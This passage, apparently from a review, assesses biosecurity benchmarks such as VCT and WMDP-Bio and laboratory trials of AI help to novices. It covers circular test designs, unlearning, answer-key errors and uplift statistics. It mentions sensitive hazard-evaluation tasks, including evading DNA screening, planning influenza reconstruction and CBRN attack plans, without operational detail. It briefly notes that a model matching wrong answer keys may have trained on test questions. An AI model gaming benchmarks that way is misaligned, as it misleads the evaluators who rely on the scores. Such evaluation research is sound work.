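An impaired model is a poor substitute for a novice, because a novice can read a question about viruses, rule out an implausible option and guess sensibly. Researchers could check for impairment by giving the original and unlearned models the answer options without the questions. If the unlearned model did much worse than the original on this test too, the drop in its normal score would overstate how many facts it had lost. An open-book test, on which models with circuit breaking did badly, would show impairment more clearly.

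Low groups can also rank differently in the two formats. Circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than filtered models on the 868 multiple-choice questions, but slightly higher when the options were hidden. Using only one format could lead to the wrong conclusion about which model had less knowledge.

### Wrong answer keys

At the top of the range, errors in the answer key can hold scores down. If 10% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, a model that always knows the truth scores 90%. The correction for guessing then needs the real ceiling in place of 1:

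k = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

A model that scores 84% on this test knows 91% of the answers, whereas the ordinary correction for guessing gives 79%. Errors in the answer key lower the scores of strong groups the most, which narrows the gap between groups.

Item response theory can allow for a ceiling below 1 with a fourth parameter, d, the highest probability of a correct answer at any level of ability. Land and Bikel used item response theory to find faulty answer keys. For each question they fitted two curves, one that rises towards 1 as ability increases and one that falls towards 0. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models are choosing a different answer from the key, and the key is probably wrong.

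A panel of strong AI models judged that 95% of the 200 questions this method flagged most strongly had wrong answer keys. Ranking questions by how often the ten best models disagreed with the key worked almost as well, at 91.5%. None of the seven benchmarks tests hazards, and Land and Bikel assumed that the keys were right for GPQA, the hardest science test among them, because judging them takes specialists. Checking the VCT and HPCT keys would take specialists too. SecureBio could still use the simpler ranking to choose which questions the specialists see first, although strong models also agree on wrong answers when a hard question is misleading.

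A model that matches wrong answer keys unusually often may have trained on the test questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark. Either would make it a misleading member of the high group. One model matched 78% of the keys that Land and Bikel had identified as wrong, while similar models matched 38%.

### Saturated tests

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, similarly rejects any fixed score as a universal sign of saturation.

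Akhtar and colleagues measure the closeness of the leaders with

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with SE. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high.

HPCT would be among the most saturated by this measure. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the best of 13 models scored 61% and the fifth-best 60%, on 100 questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions when they calculate the standard error, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. This gives

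SE = √(0.61 × 0.39 / 10 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 10) = 0.22

R is then 0.01 / 0.22 = 0.05, and the index is above 0.99. If the formula included all 100 questions, the index would still be 0.98.

A score of 61% is well below full marks, and GPT-5.5 has scored 64.7%, so HPCT looks more stagnated than saturated. The leading models may be equally good, errors in the answer key may be lowering all their scores, or 100 questions may be too few to show a difference between them.

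All 13 models also beat the experts on HPCT, but that does not make the test saturated. It could still separate the models if their abilities differed enough, and it remains useful for comparing virologists with novices, whose scores are well below the models'.

Whether a test has reached its ceiling depends on which groups are being compared. WMDP-Bio may separate a small filtered model from its unfiltered counterpart but fail to separate two leading models that both score 86%.

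Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated in Akhtar and colleagues' data, though the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as questions are added. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence about hazard benchmarks, many of which are private. Using open-ended instead of multiple-choice questions did not reduce saturation either, and those two groups were nearly equal in size.

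### How many questions are enough

Near the limits of a test, the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap in scores, so it takes more questions to detect. If two models answer n questions each, the gap between their scores p₁ and p₂ equals its 95% margin of error when

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies this to the four-option question described earlier and to a version that nobody can answer correctly by guessing. It assumes that every question on the test has the same curve.

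| Abilities compared | Scores | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 49% and 76% | about 23 |
| 2 and 3 | 96% and 99% | about 220 |
| −3 and −2 | 26% and 29% | about 2,000 |
| −3 and −2, no guessing | 1% and 5% | about 160 |

A four-option test is much worse at separating groups near its floor than near its ceiling. Strong models rarely make mistakes, so their scores vary little from one set of questions to another, whereas lucky guesses add a lot of noise to weak models' scores. WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions would not be enough to separate the two weakest models in this example. A test with answers that nobody could guess would need less than a tenth as many questions as the four-option version, which is a good reason to use select-all and written formats when the groups are weak.

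These figures are minimums, because a study with exactly this many questions would miss a real difference about half the time. It would need about twice as many to have a good chance of detecting one. Comparing the models question by question makes a difference easier to detect, because some of the noise comes from the choice of questions and affects both models alike.

For a score of 0% or 100%, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the result were certain. An exact calculation avoids this problem. If a model succeeds on all of n tasks, the lowest true success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is 0.05 to the power 1/n. For 10 tasks this is 74%. Showing that a model succeeds more than 95% of the time takes 59 tasks without a failure, and showing more than 99% takes 299. The same figures apply in reverse at the floor, so a model that fails all 10 tasks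 might still have a true success rate of up to 26%.

### Harder and agentic tests

Developers of biology tests have responded to rising scores with harder tasks. In a December 2025 talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Bryce Cai of SecureBio described many existing tests as "pretty much saturated". He presented two sets of agentic tests, ABC-Bench and ABLE, in which a model carries out a task with software tools instead of answering a question. ABLE tests whether a model can use specialised biology programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

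Agentic tests can also reach their ceilings quickly. When Reflection ran ABC-Bench's DNA fragment task on ten sequences, three of the 13 models succeeded on every attempt. Beam succeeded on 82% of its attempts, but counting only the best of three attempts at each sequence would have given it and ten other models perfect scores. ABC-Bench's task on evading DNA screening leaves more room for improvement, since the best average score was 46%. But it also has only ten sequences, so small differences between models mean little.

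Making a task harder can also push scores to the floor. Reflection recruited 20 people without a science background and gave each either Beam or another open model, Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous influenza virus. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user's score of 56 accounts for most of the difference.

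Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial only weakly supports this, because a task on which almost everyone scores zero can't distinguish a little help from none, and because no group worked without AI. The zeros do suggest that the task was too hard for most novices to complete in five hours with either model.

Cai expects the next generation of tests to go beyond human expert performance. Such tests could again distinguish new models, but they would be harder to validate on people. If specialists score almost zero, their scores can't show that they know more than novices. World Class Biology is already close to this point, with PhD biologists averaging less than 14%. Developers could include some easier questions of the same kind, on which virologists and novices still score differently, and check that models' scores on the easy and hard questions rise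 together.

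## Groups defined by the test itself

A known-groups comparison is circular when group membership or the choice of questions depends on the test itself, its questions or the sources behind them. Part of the difference between the groups' scores then comes from the design of the comparison. For example, if a teacher deletes every question that one class answered correctly, that class will score zero on the rest, whatever the test is about. Developers of hazard benchmarks can build a gap into a test in the same way.

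A shared source does no harm when the question is whether a safeguard removed the knowledge it targeted, since answering that requires testing the same knowledge. But if the question is whether the test measures hazard, a gap between the groups is weak evidence, because the design would have produced one anyway. Finding no gap is still informative, because circularity makes a gap more likely. Four of the comparisons described so far are circular to some degree.

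### VCT and the questions that novices failed

Before publishing VCT, SecureBio had non-experts try the questions with a search engine and dropped the ones they could answer. The unaided novices Zhang and colleagues later recruited were different people, but they worked under much the same conditions, with web search and no language model. They saw only questions that similar people had already failed to answer.

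Consider an invented example of such a filter. Virologists and novices both average 30% on a pool of 500 questions. On half of the questions, novices have a 40% chance of being right and virologists 20%. On the other half, the figures are reversed. The developer asks two trial novices to attempt every question and drops any that at least one of them gets right. A question that suits novices stays in the pool with probability 0.6² = 0.36, and one that suits virologists with probability 0.8² = 0.64. On average, that leaves 90 of the first kind and 160 of the second.

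| Trial novices | Questions left | Trial novices' score | New novices' score | Virologists' score | Gap, virologists minus new novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | – | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 350 | 0% | 28.6% | 31.4% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 250 | 0% | 27.2% | 32.8% | 5.6 |
| 5 | about 101 | 0% | 23.8% | 36.2% | 12.3 |

Virologists outscore the two trial novices by 33 points on a test that showed no difference before filtering. The lead falls to 5.6 points when virologists are compared with new novices, because many of the trial novices' failures were bad luck that new novices won't necessarily share. The remaining lead exists because the filter kept more of the questions that novices are bad at, and it grows as the filter gets stricter.

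Experiments on language models show the same effect. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models to filter the easy questions out of four language tests, then ranked all the models on the remaining questions. The copy of a model that took the test was trained separately from the copy that filtered the questions, much as a new novice is a different person from a trial novice. Even so, all but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when a copy of the same model had filtered the questions.

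The filtered tests also contained more questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed about. Any filter that keeps the questions test-takers fail carries this risk, because a novice will usually fail a question whose answer key is wrong. VCT has some protection because other virologists reviewed its questions.

The size of the bias in VCT is unknown, because SecureBio does not say how many questions it dropped for being searchable. Review, editing and the web trial together cut the pool from more than 500 questions to 322. If all of the roughly 178 lost questions were searchable, and both groups would have answered half of them correctly, virologists would have scored about 32% across all 500 and novices 21%. The gap would have been 11 points instead of 17, and the odds ratio 1.8 instead of 5.3. The real bias is probably smaller, because reviewers must have rejected some questions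 for other reasons, and virologists might have beaten novices on the searchable ones too.

The test also depends on the high group, because its answer key is a consensus of virologists. A virologist's score therefore partly measures agreement with colleagues. If the whole field shared a mistaken habit, answers based on it would earn credit.

The filter makes sense for SecureBio's purpose, because a question that anyone can answer with a search engine does not show what an AI model adds. The novices' 5.1% confirms that the filter also works on new people, but it is weak evidence that VCT measures skill in virology. The virologists' 22% is better evidence, because they would also have scored close to zero if the filter had only collected impossible questions.

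The filter also affects measured uplift. AI help greatly improved novices' scores on VCT, but the questions had been selected because web search failed on them. The same help would probably have improved scores less on a set that included searchable questions.

### WMDP and the papers behind its questions

Li and colleagues created their low group by making models unlearn biology. The link between the unlearning and the test has four steps:

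1. Biosecurity specialists worked out how an attacker might use AI, and divided the relevant knowledge into six categories.
2. Question writers drew on published papers in those categories to write WMDP-Bio.
3. The researchers collected the papers behind the questions and used them as the hazardous text for unlearning.
4. They tested the unlearned models on WMDP-Bio.

CUT had an additional link to the test because it used the names of the six question categories as keywords to work out how a novice's activations should differ from an expert's. The later RMU did not have this link.

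Li and colleagues did not use the test questions in the unlearning, because they wanted a method that could remove a whole subject using limited samples. But the models were still trained to scramble text that contained many of the answers.

If the question writers had asked which journal published each paper, unlearning the papers might well have lowered scores on those questions too, even though journal names are no use to an attacker.

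Li and colleagues in effect ran this check when they used CUT to remove harmless subjects from Zephyr-7B, with textbooks as the text to forget:

| Subject removed | Score on that subject, before → after | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP-Bio) | 65.5% → 29.3% | 36.2 |
| Law | 56.7% → 22.9% | 33.8 |
| Economics | 60.2% → 29.0% | 31.2 |
| Physics | 38.8% → 22.2% | 16.6 |

The economics questions separate the original model from its altered copy almost as well as WMDP-Bio does, even though they are not a hazard benchmark. The separation shows that the questions and the forgotten text cover the same subject. The claim that the subject is hazardous depends on the judgment of the specialists who chose it.

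The papers may not need to match the questions exactly. For cybersecurity, the researchers searched GitHub by keyword and had a language model select the most relevant passages, so the text shared a subject with the questions but was not their stated source. RMU still removed about as much of Zephyr-7B's margin above guessing on WMDP-Cyber as on WMDP-Bio.

The unaltered models in the high group may score well because they memorized the same papers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in models' training data.

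The circularity makes the models' low scores weaker evidence that WMDP is a valid measure of hazard. The claim that RMU is a good unlearning method is unaffected, because a method for removing a subject has to be tested on that subject. RMU's success was also not guaranteed, since older methods did much worse with the same target.

### Deep Ignorance and a filter built from the same papers

O'Brien and colleagues derived their filter from Li and colleagues' collection. They built their word list by having a language model extract terms from 15,231 of the collection's papers and check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers came from the collection.

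The second-stage classifier's main examples of what to remove were these same papers. To help it recognise the material in other forms, the researchers had a language model rewrite each paper as an article, a lecture transcript and an exam. The classifier was therefore trained on exam questions about the papers that WMDP's writers had used as sources for their own questions. The researchers then used WMDP-Bio to compare the filtered and unfiltered models.

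The researchers' other evidence is not an independent check on WMDP-Bio, because the 1,000 questions for their open-book and closed-book tests also came from abstracts in the collection. They had also used WMDP-Bio scores to decide how long to train the unfiltered model, so the high group is not independent of the test either.

O'Brien and colleagues say they did not try to settle which knowledge is dangerous and took performance on WMDP-Bio as their target. Their main claim is that filtering can keep a model from learning a chosen subject, and using the same source for the filter and the test does not weaken that claim.

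The shared source strengthens one result. The filtered models resisted further training for a long time, even though that training used the collection itself, which is about the best study material for WMDP-Bio an attacker could have. Training on unrelated virology papers would have been a much easier test of the safeguard.

As evidence about WMDP-Bio, the comparison has the same weakness as the unlearning results. The word list is broad, which helps a little because the gap can't be attributed to a few thousand particular papers. But the comparison still doesn't show whether the test measures anything narrower than virology.

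### gpt-oss and practice on public benchmarks

In the gpt-oss study, the circularity is in the high group, the biology version of the model. Wallace and colleagues trained it on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, GPQA's biology questions, the DNA-cloning part of LAB-Bench, and BioLP-Bench. A higher WMDP score after this training would have shown little more than memorization of the questions.

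They avoided the most obvious mistake by reporting results from other tests. In cybersecurity, they left out the trained model's scores on the school and university puzzles because it had been trained on those puzzles.

Some looser links between the training data and the tests remain. ProtocolQA belongs to LAB-Bench, which also supplied training questions, and BioLP-Bench involves the same task of finding mistakes in protocols. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific helped create one of the training sets and two of the tests, including the one on tacit knowledge. The tacit knowledge test was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which the trained gpt-oss beat o3. The one-point margin may be due to chance or to a shared style of question.

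TroubleshootingBench is cleaner, because its protocols were not available online and the model can't have seen the answers.

Practice on similar questions would make Wallace and colleagues' worst-case estimate too high, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model. The trained model also scored below o3 on the other three tests, and if practice inflated its scores, the real gap is larger. Such practice would make the tests harder to validate, though, because a gain on Gryphon's questions might reflect familiarity with the questions rather than greater knowledge of biology.

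### Remedies and their limits

The most thorough remedy is to group people by what they have done outside any written test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* followed novices through tasks in a physical laboratory. Researchers could give VCT to participants in such a trial and compare those who completed the tasks with those who did not. The groups would then not depend on VCT or its sources. But everyone in that trial was a novice, so their skills may differ too little for VCT to detect. A trial that included trained virologists would cover a wider range of skill but cost more.

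With altered models, researchers can build the filter from a source that the test's developers did not use, such as virology textbooks or a government list of controlled pathogens. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models come close to this independence, because the filters depended on which organism each protein came from, while the scores for mutations depended on laboratory measurements. The filter must still cover some of the same material as the test, or there is no reason to expect a gap in scores. A more independent filter therefore makes a positive result more convincing but a null result harder to interpret.

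Researchers could also leave out part of the original source. In WMDP-Bio's first release, 345 of the 1,520 questions were about viral vectors, which are viruses adapted to carry genes into cells. If a model unlearned only the papers behind the other five categories and still lost points on viral vectors, the loss would extend beyond the papers it had trained on. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues have not published which paper each question came from, so outsiders can't easily run this experiment.

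Withheld questions protect against memorised and leaked answers. In the novice study, a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. Keeping a question private doesn't change where it came from, however, and WMDP's withheld questions have the same origin as its public ones. Li and colleagues also suggest writing questions from papers published after a model's training data ends, which would stop the model from scoring well by remembering the paper.

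Testing new people removes the bias from retesting the trial novices, but not the bias from how the questions were selected. SecureBio could measure this remaining bias by giving new novices and virologists a random sample of the questions it dropped as searchable, mixed with those it kept. Weighting the dropped and kept questions by their shares of the original pool would provide an estimate of the score gap between the groups before filtering. SecureBio would need a record of why it dropped each question so that it could exclude any with a faulty answer key.

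Registering predictions beforehand stops researchers from choosing a favourable test or comparison after seeing the results, but it doesn't help when the design guarantees the result. "The filtered model will score lower on WMDP-Bio" was a safe prediction, for example, because the filter was made from WMDP's own papers. A useful prediction specifies a result that the shared source would not produce, such as a gap of a stated size on questions by other authors. Zhang and colleagues took a related precaution. The researchers who ran the sessions could not see the answers to the private benchmarks and received no results until data collection was over. This protects against influence on the participants, but not against a biased choice of questions.

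Finally, researchers can include tests that should not separate the groups. WMDP's chemistry questions were such a test for the unlearned models. They ruled out general damage but not an effect of the shared papers, because the chemistry questions came from different sources.

A sham filter would be a better control. Researchers could write a test from papers on bird migration, use O'Brien and colleagues' procedure to build a filter from the same papers, and train a model on the filtered data. The results for law and economics suggest that the bird test would separate this model from an unfiltered one quite well. WMDP-Bio would then need some other advantage over the bird test to count as a hazard benchmark. For example, people doing harmless virology work might get worse help from the model trained without virology data than from the one trained without bird migration data.

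## Whether test differences carry over to practical work

On VCT, AI help raised novices' scores from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the virologists' average. If that gain reflects practical ability, novices with AI should also do better at carrying out the work. Researchers have tested this by giving people laboratory or planning tasks, with and without AI models.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest published laboratory trial as of February 2026 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, 153 people worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques.

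An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The companies' safety filters were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, and the staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used the models.

The tasks used harmless materials to simulate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had goals but no instructions, and chose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published differences and ratios.

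| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 of 76 (78%) | 63 of 77 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
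| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, and people with models finished it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the cell culture difference was significant, at 80% against 62.5%. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out after random assignment.

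The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the group with models did better on 21. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. In an analysis that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Another analysis pooled all five tasks after the results were in, and estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

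The trial also contains a small known-groups comparison. People who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with odds 1.9 times higher for each standard deviation in test score. Prior biology experience made no visible difference. These results fit the view that general ability matters a great deal for practical work, but nobody in the trial had much experience, so any benefit from it would have been hard to detect.

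### A pilot study at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common three-day procedure. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

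On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about a quarter of the time. After those who failed tried again, the totals rose to four with o1 and three without. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without.

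The study had little chance of showing a clear benefit, because experts helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups, and the task turned out to be fairly easy even without AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish. Active Site's core tasks meet that standard, but almost nobody with AI finished them either, so a good task also has to be one that people can finish with help.

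The observations are more useful than the counts. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Using the o1 model with research mode on seemed to fix this, but its long answers slowed people down.

### Amazon's study of attack plans

Researchers can also study practical ability by having experts grade attack plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this at Amazon with an unreleased model and 527 non-experts, and reported the study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

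The researchers defined a non-expert more carefully than most studies do. In the first three fields, a participant needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject, but could not have completed a major or minor in it. Participants in the nuclear group needed no courses in nuclear science and could have taken at most two. Staff checked each person's background by hand.

Participants worked in three arms. One planned with only a search engine, one planned with the model, and a crossover arm planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism or security graded each plan without knowing whether participants had used the model.

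A gain counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons and was at least a tenth of the scale on some measure of plan quality. It also had to appear on that measure both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones.

Experts separately judged whether the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The criterion was for at least 10% of the sampled work to reach this level.

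| Field | Participants | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 139 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 120 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 135 | 26% | No |

The group sizes add up to 531, slightly more than the reported total.

All four fields met the expert-level criterion, but only one showed material uplift. The chemical and radiological ratings were almost identical, so the quality of the instruction did not predict how much the plans would improve. One possible reason is that a search engine already gave people enough of the chemical information. A benchmark that scores only a model's answers also does not measure what users could have done without the model.

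In every field, more than 95% of the model-assisted plans involved some technical instruction from the model, so all the fields met the 70% requirement and this criterion did not distinguish between them. Gupta and colleagues also used a less direct criterion, comparing the experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success with the record of real attempts. Only the radiological plans passed on every count.

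A finding of "no material uplift" can include some help from the model. When people revised their chemical plans, the model improved the non-scientific parts by almost enough to meet the standard.

Nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may come from the extra day. Requiring a gain on new plans as well makes this less of a problem. The paper's main text also describes balancing the groups by experience with language models, but does not call the assignment random.

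Amazon then trained the model to address the radiological problem and updated its filters, and in a retest the model no longer met the criteria. The grades are still experts' predictions about plans that nobody carried out.

### How large the mismatch is

The Active Site trial can be compared with the study by Zhang and colleagues because participants in both used much the same models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI help raised novices' accuracy on written and computer tasks about three and a half times. Active Site's intervals for the core laboratory tasks and for a typical task both have an upper limit of 2.62.

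Ratios of success rates can mislead when the control group does well. In cell culture, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so even perfect results with AI would have given a ratio of only 1.8. Odds ratios avoid this limit. The odds ratio is 1.8 for cell culture (approximate 95% interval 0.9 to 3.5) and 4.16 for the benchmarks (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The benefit was probably smaller in the laboratory than on the benchmarks, although the intervals overlap.

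The contrast is sharpest for work with DNA sequences. In ABC-Bench's coding task on dividing a gene into fragments, novices with AI scored 0.78 and those without it scored 0.17, the largest gap in Zhang and colleagues' study. Active Site's cloning task also began with a problem about DNA fragments, but AI help made no difference to the final result. The ABC-Bench participants could program and had a clearly stated problem, whereas Active Site's participants had to work out what the problem was.

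### Hand skills or bad advice

A common explanation is that novices know what to do but lack the manual skill to do it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes experimental skill and tacit knowledge as significant barriers for non-experts. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see a technique performed.

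But the pattern across tasks fits this explanation poorly. Cell culture depends heavily on clean technique and on judging cells by eye, yet more than half the internet group managed it. AI also seemed to help most with this task. The models did worst on cloning, which starts with a problem a person can solve at a desk.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported what went wrong in the trial. The analysis, by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, used participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Of the 77 participants with access to models, 60 requested materials for the cloning task. The trial had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several DNA fragments, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments and four more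 used the wrong method.

That left 29 people whose experiment could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. This is a 41% success rate at the bench, about twice the 21% rate among the original 56 people. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Even so, more people went wrong before the practical stage than during it, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice.

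These counts cover only the group with models. Comparing them with the same counts for the internet group would show whether bad advice from a model did more harm than a confusing search. SecureBio also built VCT and has some stake in benchmarks being useful, but the notebooks are fairly direct evidence.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, argues that people can learn basic techniques such as pipetting in days or weeks, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. VCT mainly tests diagnosis, and a novice may fail at the basic techniques before needing that skill.

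### Getting good answers out of a model

A benchmark gives the model a complete question, usually written by an expert who knows which details matter. In practical work, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge the reply. Two-fifths of Active Site's participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although most VCT questions include one. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that they were missing out.

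Heavier use did not clearly help. The estimated odds of success at cell culture were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

Zhang and colleagues' novices had a similar problem on MBCT, submitting worse answers than the models gave alone. So part of the loss occurs before anyone enters a laboratory, and better training or software might recover it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse with poor prompts than 2026 models do.

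Tests built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. For this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data.

### What the null result can and cannot rule out

Active Site planned its trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts for the same two groups were 12% and 27%. With only nine successes among 153 people, the trial had much less power, or chance of detecting a real effect, than planned. The researchers estimated its power at 36% for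 a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling.

Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to double a novice's odds of completing the core tasks or to make no difference. A trial with 36% power to detect a doubling misses it 64% of the time, and it finds no significant benefit about 95% of the time when there is none. By Bayes' rule, the null result lowers confidence in a doubling only from 50% to 40%. If the choice is instead between a tripling and no difference, confidence in the tripling falls from 50% to 22%.

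The result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from AI, but little evidence for or against a modest one. The 95% interval for the difference in core completion runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, which excludes the 15-point gain in the forecasts. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise expresses some confidence that there was no large effect.

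Detecting a modest effect takes more participants when the task is hard. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 315 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For cell culture, where 55% of the internet group succeeded, about 110 per group would be enough.

The models tested are also out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that spoiled the cloning task, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. Reflection's influenza exercise used 2026 models, but it involved only written plans.

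Even a precise null result would not show that the benchmarks are invalid, because Active Site compared people who had strong models with people who had none. If novices could not use any model well, a benchmark might still correctly identify which model gives better advice, and that difference would matter to a more skilled user. The trial is evidence against treating a high VCT score as a forecast of what a novice can do in the lab with the model's help.

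A trial would test the benchmarks themselves if it gave some groups a low-scoring model and others a high-scoring one. Including experienced biologists would show whether the benefit depends on being able to recognise bad advice. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, writes for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that adding another model to such a trial is straightforward because most costs are fixed. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Time is a harder problem, because the trial occupied four people for more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running.

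Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large trials, finding exactly where AI helps or misleads people, and turning those points into benchmark questions for testing any new model. The choice of DNA fragments in the cloning task is a good candidate because it has a checkable answer and a wrong choice made the rest of the experiment pointless.

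## Why a difference between groups does not set a harm threshold

A harm threshold is the level of ability at which people judge that a model materially raises the risk of serious harm. Known-groups results show that benchmark scores rise with ability. Setting a threshold also requires knowing how much harm becomes possible at each score.

Unaided novices score about 5% on VCT and virologists about 22%. A threshold of 6%, 14% or 21% would separate the two averages equally well. The group scores give no reason to think danger begins at any of those three scores, and it may begin below 5% or above 22%.

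The table shows three hypothetical ways a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project might depend on the VCT score of the model helping them.

| Model's VCT score | If lack of advice is the main obstacle | If advice helps only when it is nearly always right | If laboratory skill and materials are the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 22% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| 60% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
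| 95% | 6% | 5% | 0.3% |

Virologists would outscore novices in all three cases. But a model at the virologists' level would already be dangerous if advice were the main obstacle, and fairly harmless if advice had to be nearly perfect. If skill and materials were the main obstacle, even a near-perfect score would indicate little danger.

### Deriving a cut score from two groups

Exam boards face a similar problem when they set a pass mark, and one of their solutions starts from two groups. Shepard's 1980 review, *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, describes a method that Berk proposed in 1976. Berk compared students who had received instruction with students who had not, and chose the cut score that best separated the two groups. In the closely related contrasting-groups method, teachers or other judges decide who belongs in which group. Shepard likens this method to known-groups validation.

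Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, reprint the instructions that Livingston and Zieky published in 1982:

1. Judges agree on what counts as adequate skill.
2. They sort test-takers into qualified and unqualified without seeing their scores.
3. Testers work out what percentage of the people at each score are qualified, and smooth out irregularities between neighbouring scores.
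4. They set the cut at the score where this percentage reaches a chosen level.

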